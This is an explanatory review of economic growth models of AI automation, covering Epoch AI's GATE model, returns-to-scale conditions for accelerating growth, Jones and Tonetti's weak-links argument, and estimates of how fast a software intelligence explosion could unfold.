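Suppose full automation is 15 years away and would be worth $50 trillion a year, roughly what the world now pays in wages. If consumption per person grows at 3%, investors require a return of 9.35%, and bringing automation forward by one year is worth about $12 trillion today. If consumption per person grew at 20% throughout, they would require 34%, and bringing automation forward by one year would be worth only $0.3 trillion. Rapid growth in GATE therefore funds investment but also limits it, because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save.

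Adjustment costs are a second reason to begin early. Adding chips equal to the whole existing stock in one year costs ten times their list price. Buying half of them in each of two years costs less than four times list price, ignoring depreciation and the effect of the first year's purchases on the second year's cost.

These adjustment costs also slow the chip stock's response to any change in spending. If the stock is growing at 70% a year and spending falls by 1%, purchases fall by only 0.37% at first, because buying chips more slowly also lowers their price. If spending stays 1% lower, the stock eventually ends up 1% lower than it would have been, but half of that drop takes almost two years. Without adjustment costs, it would take about eight months.

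### Default results

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, reported that the model's planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. It takes most of this money from ordinary capital. During automation, output grows at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Even with modest returns to research, the world builds enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

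In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) later described the default run in more detail. AI investment in 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of output, while the *GATE* paper puts all the world's saving at around 27% of output. Potlogea and Ho don't explain why the initial investment is higher than in the launch post. Output grows at 23% in 2027. Growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30%, the usual definition of explosive growth, when AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks.

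Some of this speed comes from the starting values. GATE begins with enough computing to perform 10^28 operations a year, and the planner can put all of it into training, whereas Davidson limits the largest run to a tenth of the world's computing. With the full gain from longer thinking, one year's operations are equivalent to a training run of 10^30.5 operations, almost exactly the threshold for further automation. On these numbers, the planner could reach that threshold within about a year without buying any chips.

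Potlogea and Ho were surprised that bottlenecks did so little to prevent fast growth, but the CES function suggests why. With plenty of AI on every automated task, going from 10% to 30% automation raises output by at most about 51% before ordinary capital adjusts. Even with that limit, output can grow by about 23% a year if the increase in automation takes two years. Bottlenecks limit how much each step of automation can raise output, but automation can still advance quickly, and in GATE its progress depends on effective compute.

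GATE's developers call the default run's 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, so even they hardly regard that run as a forecast. Epoch AI's documentation also says that GATE is better suited to showing the general pattern of events than to giving exact numbers.

### Runs with more obstacles

Epoch AI built three optional additions to slow the model down. One makes the planner undervalue research, as a firm would if competitors could copy its discoveries. Another makes investors unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. The last stops workers from moving out of automated tasks.

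Potlogea and Ho ran the model with all three obstacles together. Output still grew 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century, and growth still became explosive around full automation. In the default run, growth at 40% automation appears to be between 20% and 30% a year, so the obstacles roughly halve it but leave it well above normal.

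Investment in 2025 barely changes when GATE's planner undervalues research, counting each research dollar as ten cents. With λ at 0.14, this lowers the apparent effect of research on progress by only 28%, and it doesn't affect the apparent value of chips. (The formula printed in the paper omits a factor and would make research look more rewarding.) This is therefore a weak test of whether firms invest less than GATE's planner because they can't capture the benefits of AI.

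Uncertainty had a much larger effect. When investors also thought there was a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks, AI investment in 2025 fell from 24% of output to about 15%. In this version of the model, however, the most optimistic possibility always turns out to be true, so investors spend too little at first, then become certain that automation will reach 100% once it passes 30%. The model doesn't include a case in which investors spend $25 trillion and AI automates less than they expected.

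In Epoch AI's experience, the four most important parameters are the training requirement for full automation, the size of the gap, the returns to hardware research, and the returns to software research. Davidson's ranking also places three of these among the most important, but it doesn't include hardware returns. According to the documentation, a full sensitivity analysis is still to come.

### What slower output growth would do

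In the *GATE* paper, output limits the planner's total budget, and the planner can change how much of it goes to each use. None of the runs described above includes a recession or a slowdown that starts outside AI, so the effects of one have to be worked out from the equations.

The first effect is on the budget. If output falls permanently by 5% and the planner keeps all spending shares the same, the world spends 5% less on chips and research. If the chip stock continues to grow at about 70% a year and efficiency at its starting rates, then after ten years the chip stock is 5% smaller than it would otherwise have been, before counting FLOP per dollar, which is about 2% lower. Software is 2% to 3.5% lower, depending on which version of the returns is correct. Together, these reductions lower effective compute by 8% to 10%. If effective compute is doubling every eight months by then, AI is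 about five weeks behind.

Slower growth could instead encourage AI investment by lowering interest rates. Suppose everyone learns that output per person will grow one percentage point more slowly from now on, for reasons unrelated to AI. The required return falls by 1.45 points, so a given payoff ten years away is worth 16% more today. But the payoff shrinks by 10%, because AI will be doing work in a smaller economy. Together, these changes make AI investment about 5% more valuable, so the planner might spend a larger share of output on AI.

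If the slowdown comes from lower population growth instead, consumption per person grows as before and the required return doesn't change. The payoff is still 10% smaller, so AI investment becomes less attractive. Changing a growth rate in GATE can simulate only this second kind of slowdown, because general productivity never grows in the model. But the result would be hard to interpret, since lower population growth also makes the planner give less weight to the future, when there will be fewer people.

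A short recession gives the planner a reason to postpone investment. If consumption falls by 5% this year and recovers next year, it grows unusually fast during the recovery, which raises the required return for that year by about seven percentage points. But adjustment costs discourage a long pause, because catching up afterwards means buying chips faster and paying more for each.

All of these effects are small beside a change in what investors expect from AI. In Potlogea and Ho's run, doubts about automation cut initial AI spending by more than a third although output hadn't changed. If AI spending were a constant share of output, output would have to fall by more than a third to do the same. In GATE, a slowdown would therefore hurt AI most if investors took it as a sign that automation was less profitable than they had hoped. Davidson's model can't represent this because it assumes a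 path for investment.

### Reviews and doubts

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub strongly recommended the paper for an economics journal. He particularly liked that hardware research in the model improves only new chips, while better software improves all chips. He thought nobody had modelled this difference before, although Davidson's simulation also includes it.

Golub mainly doubts GATE's assumption that ρ stays the same throughout automation. AI that does routine work makes experienced staff more productive, but later AI might supervise or replace them. If ρ changed over time or differed between industries, even the general pattern of the results could change. New tasks, which GATE leaves out, could have a similar effect.

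He also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies, which could shift timelines considerably because investment builds up over many years. He questioned whether firms invest too little in AI research. They may overspend in a race for a monopoly, and they don't pay for the harm that AI might do. Epoch AI's addition for research can only lower investment, so it can represent underinvestment but not overinvestment.

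Golub also objected to the assumption that a larger training run makes difficult tasks cheaper to run. The largest models usually cost the most per word they produce. The assumption can still hold if they need far fewer words to finish a task, but he thought the paper should have shown this with numbers.

Greenblatt praised the way the model reinvests AI's earnings in chip factories but thought its treatment of advanced AI was fatally flawed. He thought it effectively ignored AI that works faster or better than people. Such AI might speed up research in ways that extra spending doesn't capture, or build chip factories much faster than people can, which would reduce the adjustment costs. He also pointed out that GATE sets aside no computing for research experiments, though he believed these used more than either training or useful work at the time. Even the online version's 95th-percentile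 scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation.

Epoch AI itself considers the default run too fast, but that complaint is about the beginning, when the planner spends implausibly large sums. The absence of superhuman research and general technical progress makes the model too slow near the end. Potlogea and Ho add that software can't improve by several orders of magnitude in a year in GATE unless the whole economy also grows at absurd rates, perhaps above 1,000% a year.

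Many economists expect far less growth. Potlogea and Ho cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American GDP by less than 2% over ten years, and they say confident scepticism is the dominant view among economists. Sceptics have told them that GATE ignores the time firms take to adopt new technology and the robots needed for manual work. GATE also assumes perfect competition, but a few powerful AI companies might restrict supply to keep prices high, which would slow the growth of the digital workforce. Each of these factors would reduce how much output rises with effective compute, and therefore how much money is reinvested in chips.

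Potlogea and Ho still came to think that explosive growth was possible under a wider range of assumptions than they had believed, and that the world may be investing too little in AI. They recommend moderate confidence rather than near-certainty in either direction. The first conclusion has better support, because fast growth occurred despite all three obstacles. The second depends on the difference between $25 trillion and what investors actually spend, which Potlogea and Ho admit they can't fully explain. Investors could be too cautious, or they could know about obstacles that GATE leaves out.

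## When several research sectors feed one another: conditions for accelerating growth

GATE's simulated economy grows explosively under many settings, but the model has so many components that it's hard to tell which assumptions cause this. Economists can solve smaller growth models exactly, and these give a condition under which growth keeps accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. Growth also accelerated for a long stretch of world history, for reasons that may apply to AI.

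### How output used to raise population

Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. Davidson's 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy explains this acceleration by a feedback loop between ideas and people. New ideas raised output, higher output supported a larger population, and more people had more ideas.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a single equation to estimates of GWP going back to 10,000 BCE. Without its random shocks and its term for depreciation, it reads:

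g(GWP) = s × GWP^0.55

where s is a constant. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. Starting from growth of 3% a year, the doublings take 19 years, 13 years, 9 years, 6 years and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 61 years. With the shocks included, Roodman's median year for output to become infinite is 2047.

Roodman points out that infinite output would break the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could speed up greatly or collapse. The date also depends on the size of the economy in 2019 and ignores how fast it was growing. For output to become infinite in 2047, the simplified equation requires growth of about 6.5% in 2019, which is roughly twice the actual rate. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an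 equation of the same form to world population, and it gave an infinite population on 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1% a year.

In Davidson's account, the loop broke around 1880, when people in the richest countries began having fewer children as output rose, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Income per person in those countries has since grown at about 2% a year without speeding up. Davidson puts about 75% probability on semi-endogenous growth as the explanation. If that is right, growth should slow this century as slower population growth limits the number of researchers, unless something replaces the link from output to population.

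AI could replace it because output can buy chips, and chips can run AI that does research. Davidson assumes that chip spending grows 22% a year after wake-up. At that rate, the number of AI workers would double about every three years even if neither chips nor software improved, much faster than human populations have ever grown.

In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, the economists all thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year up to 2100. But the survey showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century and didn't mention AI, so it is weak evidence of whether they would reject this argument.

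### The returns-to-scale condition

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, start from two equations. Let K be the stock of everything useful that output can buy, and A the general level of technology:

output = A × K^β

g(A) = c × (research spending)^λ × A^(−φ)

Here 1% more K raises output by β%. The other exponents have the same roles as in GATE, so the returns to research are again r = λ/φ.

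To find the condition, suppose output has grown at a steady rate g for a long time and the world has always invested the same shares of it. K then grows at g as well. Technology can keep growing steadily only if the drag from harder ideas cancels the growth in research spending, which means φ × g(A) = λ × g, or g(A) = r × g. Adding the two contributions gives:

growth returned to output = (r + β) × g

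So r + β is the loop gain of this economy. If it is below one, growth fades without an outside push, such as a rising population. If it is above one, growth accelerates until output in the model becomes infinite at a definite date. Growth stays steady without an outside push only if r + β is exactly one, and nothing in the model explains why it would be.

Erdil and Besiroglu set r at 0.32 for the American economy, based on work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on how ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.6, r + β is 0.92. An extra percentage point of growth then produces another 0.92 points, then 0.85, then 0.78, and the total, including the original point, approaches 12.5 points. If β is 0.8, r + β is 1.12, and the same extra point produces 1.12 points, then 1.25, then 1.40, so the total grows without limit. The threshold for β is 0.68, where r + β equals 1.

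Without AI, K is machines and buildings, which earn roughly 40% of income. A β of 0.4 gives a loop gain of 0.72, which is consistent with growth not having accelerated since 1880. AI that can replace workers raises β because output can then buy more labour. If AI could replace all workers, doubling the number of factories and workers should double output, so β would be one. Land or raw materials in fixed supply would keep β below one, though they would have to matter a lot to bring it under 0.68.

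An economy can pass the threshold and still be far from explosive growth. Suppose, in the same two equations, that doubling research spending doubles the pace of progress. With β at 0.8, each doubling of output on the long-run path raises the growth rate by only 8% of its current value, so an economy growing at 3% would take about 310 years to reach infinite output. With β at one, each doubling raises the growth rate by 18%, and the same economy would take about 140 years. Both paths are far slower than Roodman's curve. For a takeoff within years, AI would have to raise the growth rate sharply at the outset as well as push the loop gain above one.

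Erdil and Besiroglu give a reason to expect such a jump even without new ideas. In their model, technology and returns to scale are constant, and the economy invests part of its output in digital workers and part in ordinary capital. Growth exceeds 30% a year, their definition of explosive, if a digital worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. They estimate the cost at about $15,000 by dividing a guess at the computation a human brain does in a year (3 × 10^22 operations) by the operations a dollar of hardware provides in a year. At that cost, the economy has to save only 20% of its output, an ordinary rate in Western countries. It would have to save 43% if a digital worker cost $45,000, and all of its output at $150,000.

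The brain estimate is uncertain by far more than a factor of ten, so the 20% is not very reliable. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50%. They think regulation, scarce inputs or the pace of automation could prevent it, but they also think most objections lack an estimate of how much growth the obstacle would allow.

### How many tasks machines must be able to do

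The β in this condition combines all the work that AI might take over. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides this work into tasks and ranks them by complexity, meaning the computation a machine needs to do them. At any moment, machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and people must do the rest. A CES function with ρ below zero combines the tasks.

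Suppose machines and people are equally good at any task that machines can do, and measure capital K and labour L in the same units of work. If machines can do a share of tasks larger than K/(K + L), there isn't enough capital to cover all of them, so some people work alongside the machines. All tasks then get the same amount of work and output takes a very simple form:

output = A × (K + L)

When there is three times as much capital as labour, diminishing returns to capital disappear once machines can do more than 75% of tasks. This corresponds to a β of one for large K.

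The economy stays in that state only if automation continues. As capital grows from three times labour to nine times, the threshold rises from 75% to 90%. If automation stopped at 75%, labour would become the scarce input again, and more capital would eventually add almost nothing to output.

Fast capital growth by itself also settles at a steady rate if technology, A, is constant. Growth can accelerate without limit only if technology also responds to output. Korinek and Suh extend their model with a sector that produces innovations and show that sufficient automation can then cause a growth singularity, in which output takes off. By the returns-to-scale condition, any positive r is enough once β is one. Sufficient automation therefore means that the share of tasks machines can do stays above K/(K + L) as capital accumulates, and that some of the extra output, or the machines it buys, goes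 into research.

Whether automation can eventually cover all work depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, as the brain's finite computing power suggests, automation is complete at some definite date; otherwise, some work always remains for people. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation in 20 years and in five, with growth reaching about ten times that of a business-as-usual scenario, in which task complexity has no limit and growth resembles the last century's. Scarce minerals or other fixed inputs can end this rapid growth and lead to stagnation. However, their baseline model takes the pace of automation as given, so output does not affect how quickly machines learn new tasks.

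### Several kinds of research at once

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) brings that effect back. Its model has an innovation network, in which progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive. For instance, better chips help people develop algorithms, and better algorithms let AI do more chip research. The paper distinguishes this technological loop from an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

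*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column on the paper, lists the only three inputs the test needs: labour's share of income, the strength of diminishing returns in each kind of research, and the fraction of tasks automated in each sector. The estimates of diminishing returns come from Bloom and colleagues and from Ho and colleagues. If the same fraction of tasks is automated in every sector, the threshold for accelerating growth is only 13%.

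A simplified version of the network, with round numbers in place of the paper's calibration, shows where so low a figure comes from. Take r as 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software, as in the slowdown calculations, and 0.32 for general technology. Labour earns 60% of income. Now suppose effective compute grows by an extra 1%, and follow it once around the network:

- In software research, if AI does a fraction f of the tasks, research input rises by f% and software by 1.25f%.
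- In hardware research, the same steps raise FLOP per dollar by 5f%.
- In the production of goods and services, output first rises by 0.6f%. Firms then add machines and buildings in proportion, which brings the rise to f%, and chip spending follows output.
- In general research, technology improves by 0.32f%, and after firms add capital, output and chip spending rise by 0.53f%.

Growth accelerates if the returns add up to more than the original 1%:

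1.25 f(software) + 5 f(hardware) + f(goods) + 0.53 f(general research) > 1

If automation is equal in every sector, the sum is 7.8f, which passes one when f reaches 13%. In the slowdown calculations, which left out general research, the loop gain reached one at a similar level, 14%.

| Where AI does tasks | Threshold with feedback from output | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors equally | 13% | 16% |
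| Hardware research only | 20% | 20% |
| Software research only | 80% | 80% |
| Software research, with 5% of tasks in the other sectors | 54% of software tasks | 60% |
| All sectors equally, after chips reach physical limits | 36% | 80% |

When hardware research has high returns, removing output raises the automation threshold only from 13% to 16%. But if chips could no longer improve, removing output would raise the threshold from 36% to 80%, because buying more chips would be the main way left to add to the gains from software.

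These thresholds concern long-run growth, and the largest term in the sum, hardware research, is also the slowest to respond. An economy might therefore pass the 13% threshold well before growth visibly accelerated.

In the paper's own simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors. With settings based on trends in AI progress, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. In the simplified sum, that much automation returns 1.6% for each 1%, well above the threshold, and software contributes four-fifths of the total. If software returns were one, the total would still be 1.3, but if they were 0.6, the total would fall below one. The six-year figure therefore depends heavily on software returns, which researchers have measured poorly.

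### Returns that fall as research expands

Such a test uses today's returns, which may not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds human labour, computing for experiments and training data to a model with two feedback loops. The condition for self-sustaining progress keeps the same form, but the effects of each input can weaken over time. If labs run far more AI researchers without more people to direct them or more computing for their experiments, each additional AI researcher achieves less. Progress could therefore meet the condition for a while and later fall short of it.

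Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the standard assumption that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. If doubling research effort speeds progress by 62%, which is Davidson's best guess, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times faster. The work would have to divide into an enormous number of useful pieces that people or AIs could do at the same time and then fit back together. Nobody has data on research effort anywhere near that scale. The essay concludes that a technological explosion is still probable but may come later than standard models predict.

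Bottlenecks between tasks also weaken the loops. The weights in the simplified sum are valid only if each automated task keeps its share of costs, but with ρ below zero that share shrinks as AI makes the tasks cheaper. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

### Weak links

How fast automation spreads is also central to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They argue that growth will accelerate, but very slowly, because output depends on the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links. Tasks are much worse substitutes in Jones and Tonetti's model, where the elasticity of substitution is 0.3 (ρ of about −2.3), than in Davidson's, where it is 0.67 (ρ of −0.5).

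They begin with the effect of making some tasks free. If those tasks account for a share s of today's costs and σ is the elasticity, output is multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

Davidson's guess of a sixfold gain corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.71 if cognitive work accounts for half of output. With an elasticity of 0.3, the gain would be only 35%, so most of the difference comes from the elasticity rather than from any disagreement about AI.

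The formula also assumes no other changes, so displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks and the output of those tasks stays the same. If all the labour and capital that had done a third of the economy's work moved smoothly to the other tasks, the 19% would become about 79%. This is an upper limit, since an accountant can't easily become an electrician, so the true figure lies between the two.

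The strongest support for weak links comes from computing. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides for a May 2026 talk, that a person's pocket now holds over 100 million times as many transistors as in the early 1970s. Yet prices have fallen so fast that computing still accounts for a small share of the economy. In his paper of the same name, he explains that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. AI might be different because it could take over such decisions, and past computers offer little evidence about that.

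### How fast the weak links disappear

Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on American growth since 1950. Within a given task, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. Most of the benefit of automation came from moving more tasks to machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, business productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023.

These estimates depend on knowing which tasks firms automated and when. Jones and Tonetti got this information from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and call the measurement heroic. They also lowered their estimate of the gap between machines and people from five points or more in their January draft to three in the March draft.

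In their model, growth in output per person is roughly:

growth = improvement of people + (automation rate)/(1 − σ)

The share of tasks left to people fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023. The automation rate is how fast this share shrinks, here 1.7% a year, which halves it every 41 years. Dividing the rate by 1 − σ multiplies it by 1.43. People are assumed to improve at 0.5% a year.

In the first of two simulated futures, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth in income per person rises from 2% now to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. For 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually do every task or people permanently keep 3% of them. In the second future, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the automation rate is 4%. Growth then passes 6% by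 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, in which case growth eventually falls back to the pace at which people improve.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate a loop gain, which is 0.95 in the historical case and 2.06 in the computer case. With population growing at 1%, a gain of 0.95 implies long-run growth of 19% a year, but the economy takes far more than a century to approach that rate. Even at 2.06, growth takes 40 years to explode, partly because the stock of ideas grows at only 1% a year in 2020 and research always receives the same share of output. The model has no investment boom like the one that follows wake-up. It also can't represent a burst of progress in AI software alone, because a single stock of ideas improves every machine.

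These two assumptions help explain why Davidson and colleagues get a singularity within six years, while Jones and Tonetti's fastest case takes four decades. Both papers allow a singularity if automation moves quickly enough, and they disagree mainly about how quickly it will. The literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) instead presents them as disagreeing about whether bottlenecks prevent a singularity.

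*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise traces the gap between economists and AI developers largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Its example is an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti, in which AI raised output by only 4% by 2040. In the fastest case in Jones's May slides, growth was 13% a year in 2040, up from just under 10% in the March draft.

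Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, predicts annual growth of at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones considers. Under the growth formula with an elasticity of 0.3, 30% growth requires the share of tasks left to people to shrink by about 21% a year, halving roughly every three and a half years. That is twelve times the historical rate and five times the rate in the computer industry. With Davidson's elasticity, the share would need to shrink by only 10% a year, which is still six times the historical rate. Jones's example of slow automation is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 race for driverless vehicles held by DARPA, the American defence research agency. But driving is a single task with a physical machine and strict safety rules, so it may be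 a poor guide to how quickly AI takes over work that people do on computers.

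## Models of AI research that leave the wider economy out

Every loop so far has involved the world's output, at least as a step toward more chips. A shorter loop runs entirely inside AI companies. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and these improve the software again. This can happen even if GWP, FLOP per dollar and the number of chips all stay constant. Forecasters call the runaway version a software intelligence explosion.

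This loop could also be much faster than the economic one, because a company can use an improved AI for research almost immediately. If the loop is strong enough, it might finish before a change in output growth had much effect.

### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the semi-endogenous law with AI as the only researcher. (Davidson is one of the co-authors, along with senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic.) In growth rates, their law of motion reads:

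g(software) = (research labour)^λ × software^(−β)

Here λ measures how much faster progress gets when there is more research labour, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research labour is proportional to software and the law becomes:

g(software) = c × software^(λ−β)

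where c is a constant. The returns to research, r, are λ/β. If r is above one, growth rises as software improves. If it is below one, growth falls, though it never quite stops.

For example, let β be 1 and λ be 1.4. A doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies their progress by 2^1.4, or 2.6. Ideas are now twice as hard to find, so growth is 1.3 times as fast as before. With λ at 0.7, the extra researchers multiply progress by only 1.6, and growth slows by about a fifth. Each case in the table starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months.

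| Software | r = 1.4 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Third doubling | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| First three together | 10.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
| First nine together | 17 | 40.5 | 107 |

After three doublings in software quality, the cases are still only half a year apart. After nine doublings, when software is 512 times better, one case has taken less than a year and a half and another has taken nearly nine years.

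Converting better software into more researchers is simple if the software lets each chip run more copies of the same AI. If it instead makes the AI more capable, modelers have to decide how many ordinary researchers the better AI is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number also rises in proportion to software, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

### Estimates of r and the size of the acceleration

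Forethought, a research organisation, published the two reports that did most to bring this argument into the debate. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns without any more chips. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) then simulates the result. A later paper, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects the published estimates of r:

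| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most central estimates of r lie above one, but three of the five ranges extend below it. Ho and Whitfill's range for language models stays above one, but they measured research labour only roughly, by counting the people who had published papers in the field. If researchers in neighbouring fields also contributed, and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate of r is wrong.

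Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three fields that Ho and Whitfill studied and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They take an initial doubling time of 4.5 months from recent estimates of training efficiency. With these numbers, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times faster after about 17 months.

That λ is surprisingly high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, as if researchers helped one another more than they duplicated one another's work. Davidson's best guess of 0.7 implies the opposite. If λ is 0.7 and r stays the same, a tenfold acceleration takes 17 doublings instead of nine, and about 32 months. If software also starts out tripling each year, which is another common estimate, it takes 7.6 months to double at first, and the tenfold acceleration takes four and a half years. People who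 agree on r can therefore disagree by a factor of three about how long the acceleration takes.

The calculation also leaves out any jump when AI first takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a day of a researcher's work takes about 500,000. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands of people. With λ at 0.7, a thousand times as many researchers would shorten the first doubling from 4.5 months to about a day. Hardly anyone believes that, and the paper warns that the law may fail for such large amounts of labour.

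The size of the explosion depends on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. At today's pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, a thousandfold gain would take 3.7 years and a ten-billionfold gain would take 12.5 years. In the r = 1.4 case, both would arrive within 19 months, because the later doublings take almost no time. Davidson and Houlden estimated the limit mostly by asking people how far efficiency could exceed that of the human brain. One of them later agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty is far wider than in the simulation, which would mean giving more probability to very dramatic explosions.

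A deeper problem with the evidence for r is that software improved while computing power was growing very fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the additional chips. If so, r would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing. Chan and colleagues also list reasons the estimates may be too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and a few brilliant AI researchers might achieve things that any number of mediocre ones could not.

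### Experiments need chips, and chips need money

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. According to figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If experiments limit progress, a company could have millions of AI researchers, but most would be waiting for chips. The company would need money to buy more chips, and that money comes from economic output.

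Much depends on how many chips a useful experiment needs after software improves. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments, each using 1% as many chips as its largest training run. Its software then becomes twice as efficient. If researchers can still learn what they need from AI of the old capability, each experiment needs half as many chips and the company can run 200. But the largest run still uses as many chips as before and now produces more capable AI. If a useful experiment has to be 1% of the size of that run, it also needs as many chips as before, and the company can still run only 100.

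Whitfill and Wu's estimates of ρ conflict because of this difference. Chan and colleagues conclude from the estimates that a software explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow with the largest runs, and that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an estimate that salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a large model. For a rough calculation, suppose researchers and experiments combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with weights of one third and two thirds, and that the measured r of 1.39 comes from years in which both grew together. If better software makes experiments cheaper, both keep growing, r remains 1.39 and progress accelerates. If it doesn't, only the number of researchers grows, the effective r is a third of 1.39, or 0.46, and progress fades. A negative ρ would make it fade faster.

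One reply to the objection is that researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, and a huge AI workforce might get better at it. Another is that this workforce could concentrate on ideas that need few experiments. Eth and Davidson think such workarounds could still allow a runaway loop. These replies are plausible, but they describe what researchers might do, and AI companies hold the data that would show how well it works.

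Another version of the objection concerns the algorithms themselves. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the danger with an extreme formula:

capability = min(software, training compute) × training compute

With training compute at 100, raising software from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising software further doesn't increase capability until someone buys more chips. The evidence could also have a milder explanation, which is that researchers found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year, and would have found different ones without that expectation.

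A large training run can last three months or more, but in the r = 1.4 case the third doubling takes only 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. To keep up that pace, companies would have to improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, or learn to train new ones much faster. Chan and colleagues think both are possible but don't know how far either can go.

### Forecasts in which computing keeps growing

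The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines the software loop with a changing supply of chips and people. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) first extrapolates METR's time horizon to the point where AI can do all of a company's coding. In the next stage, AI improves its research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the last stage, AI does all the research and improves towards superintelligence.

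The growth rates of compute and labour vary over time in the model. The group sees a significant chance that both will slow fairly soon, as companies meet limits on chip production, investment, recruitment or energy. A slowdown bends the time-horizon trend downwards, while AI's help with research bends it upwards. But the user sets the slowdown as an input, and the model leaves out any effect of AI on economic output or of output on chip spending.

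Faster coding helps less and less as the company runs short of computing for experiments. The fastest takeoffs therefore come from better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment. Much as in the simpler law, taste has to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. If it does, AI can go from the level of the best human researcher to superintelligence within months. Otherwise, the acceleration dies out, and reaching superintelligence requires more chips.

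Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusts the model's results by hand to account for what it leaves out. He puts the chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within a year at 30%, up from 26%, and within three years at 60%, up from 43%. His main reasons are that AI could also automate chip research, chip production and the economy in general, and that researchers could move to work that needs less computing. The adjustment is larger for slower takeoffs, which give the economy time to respond.

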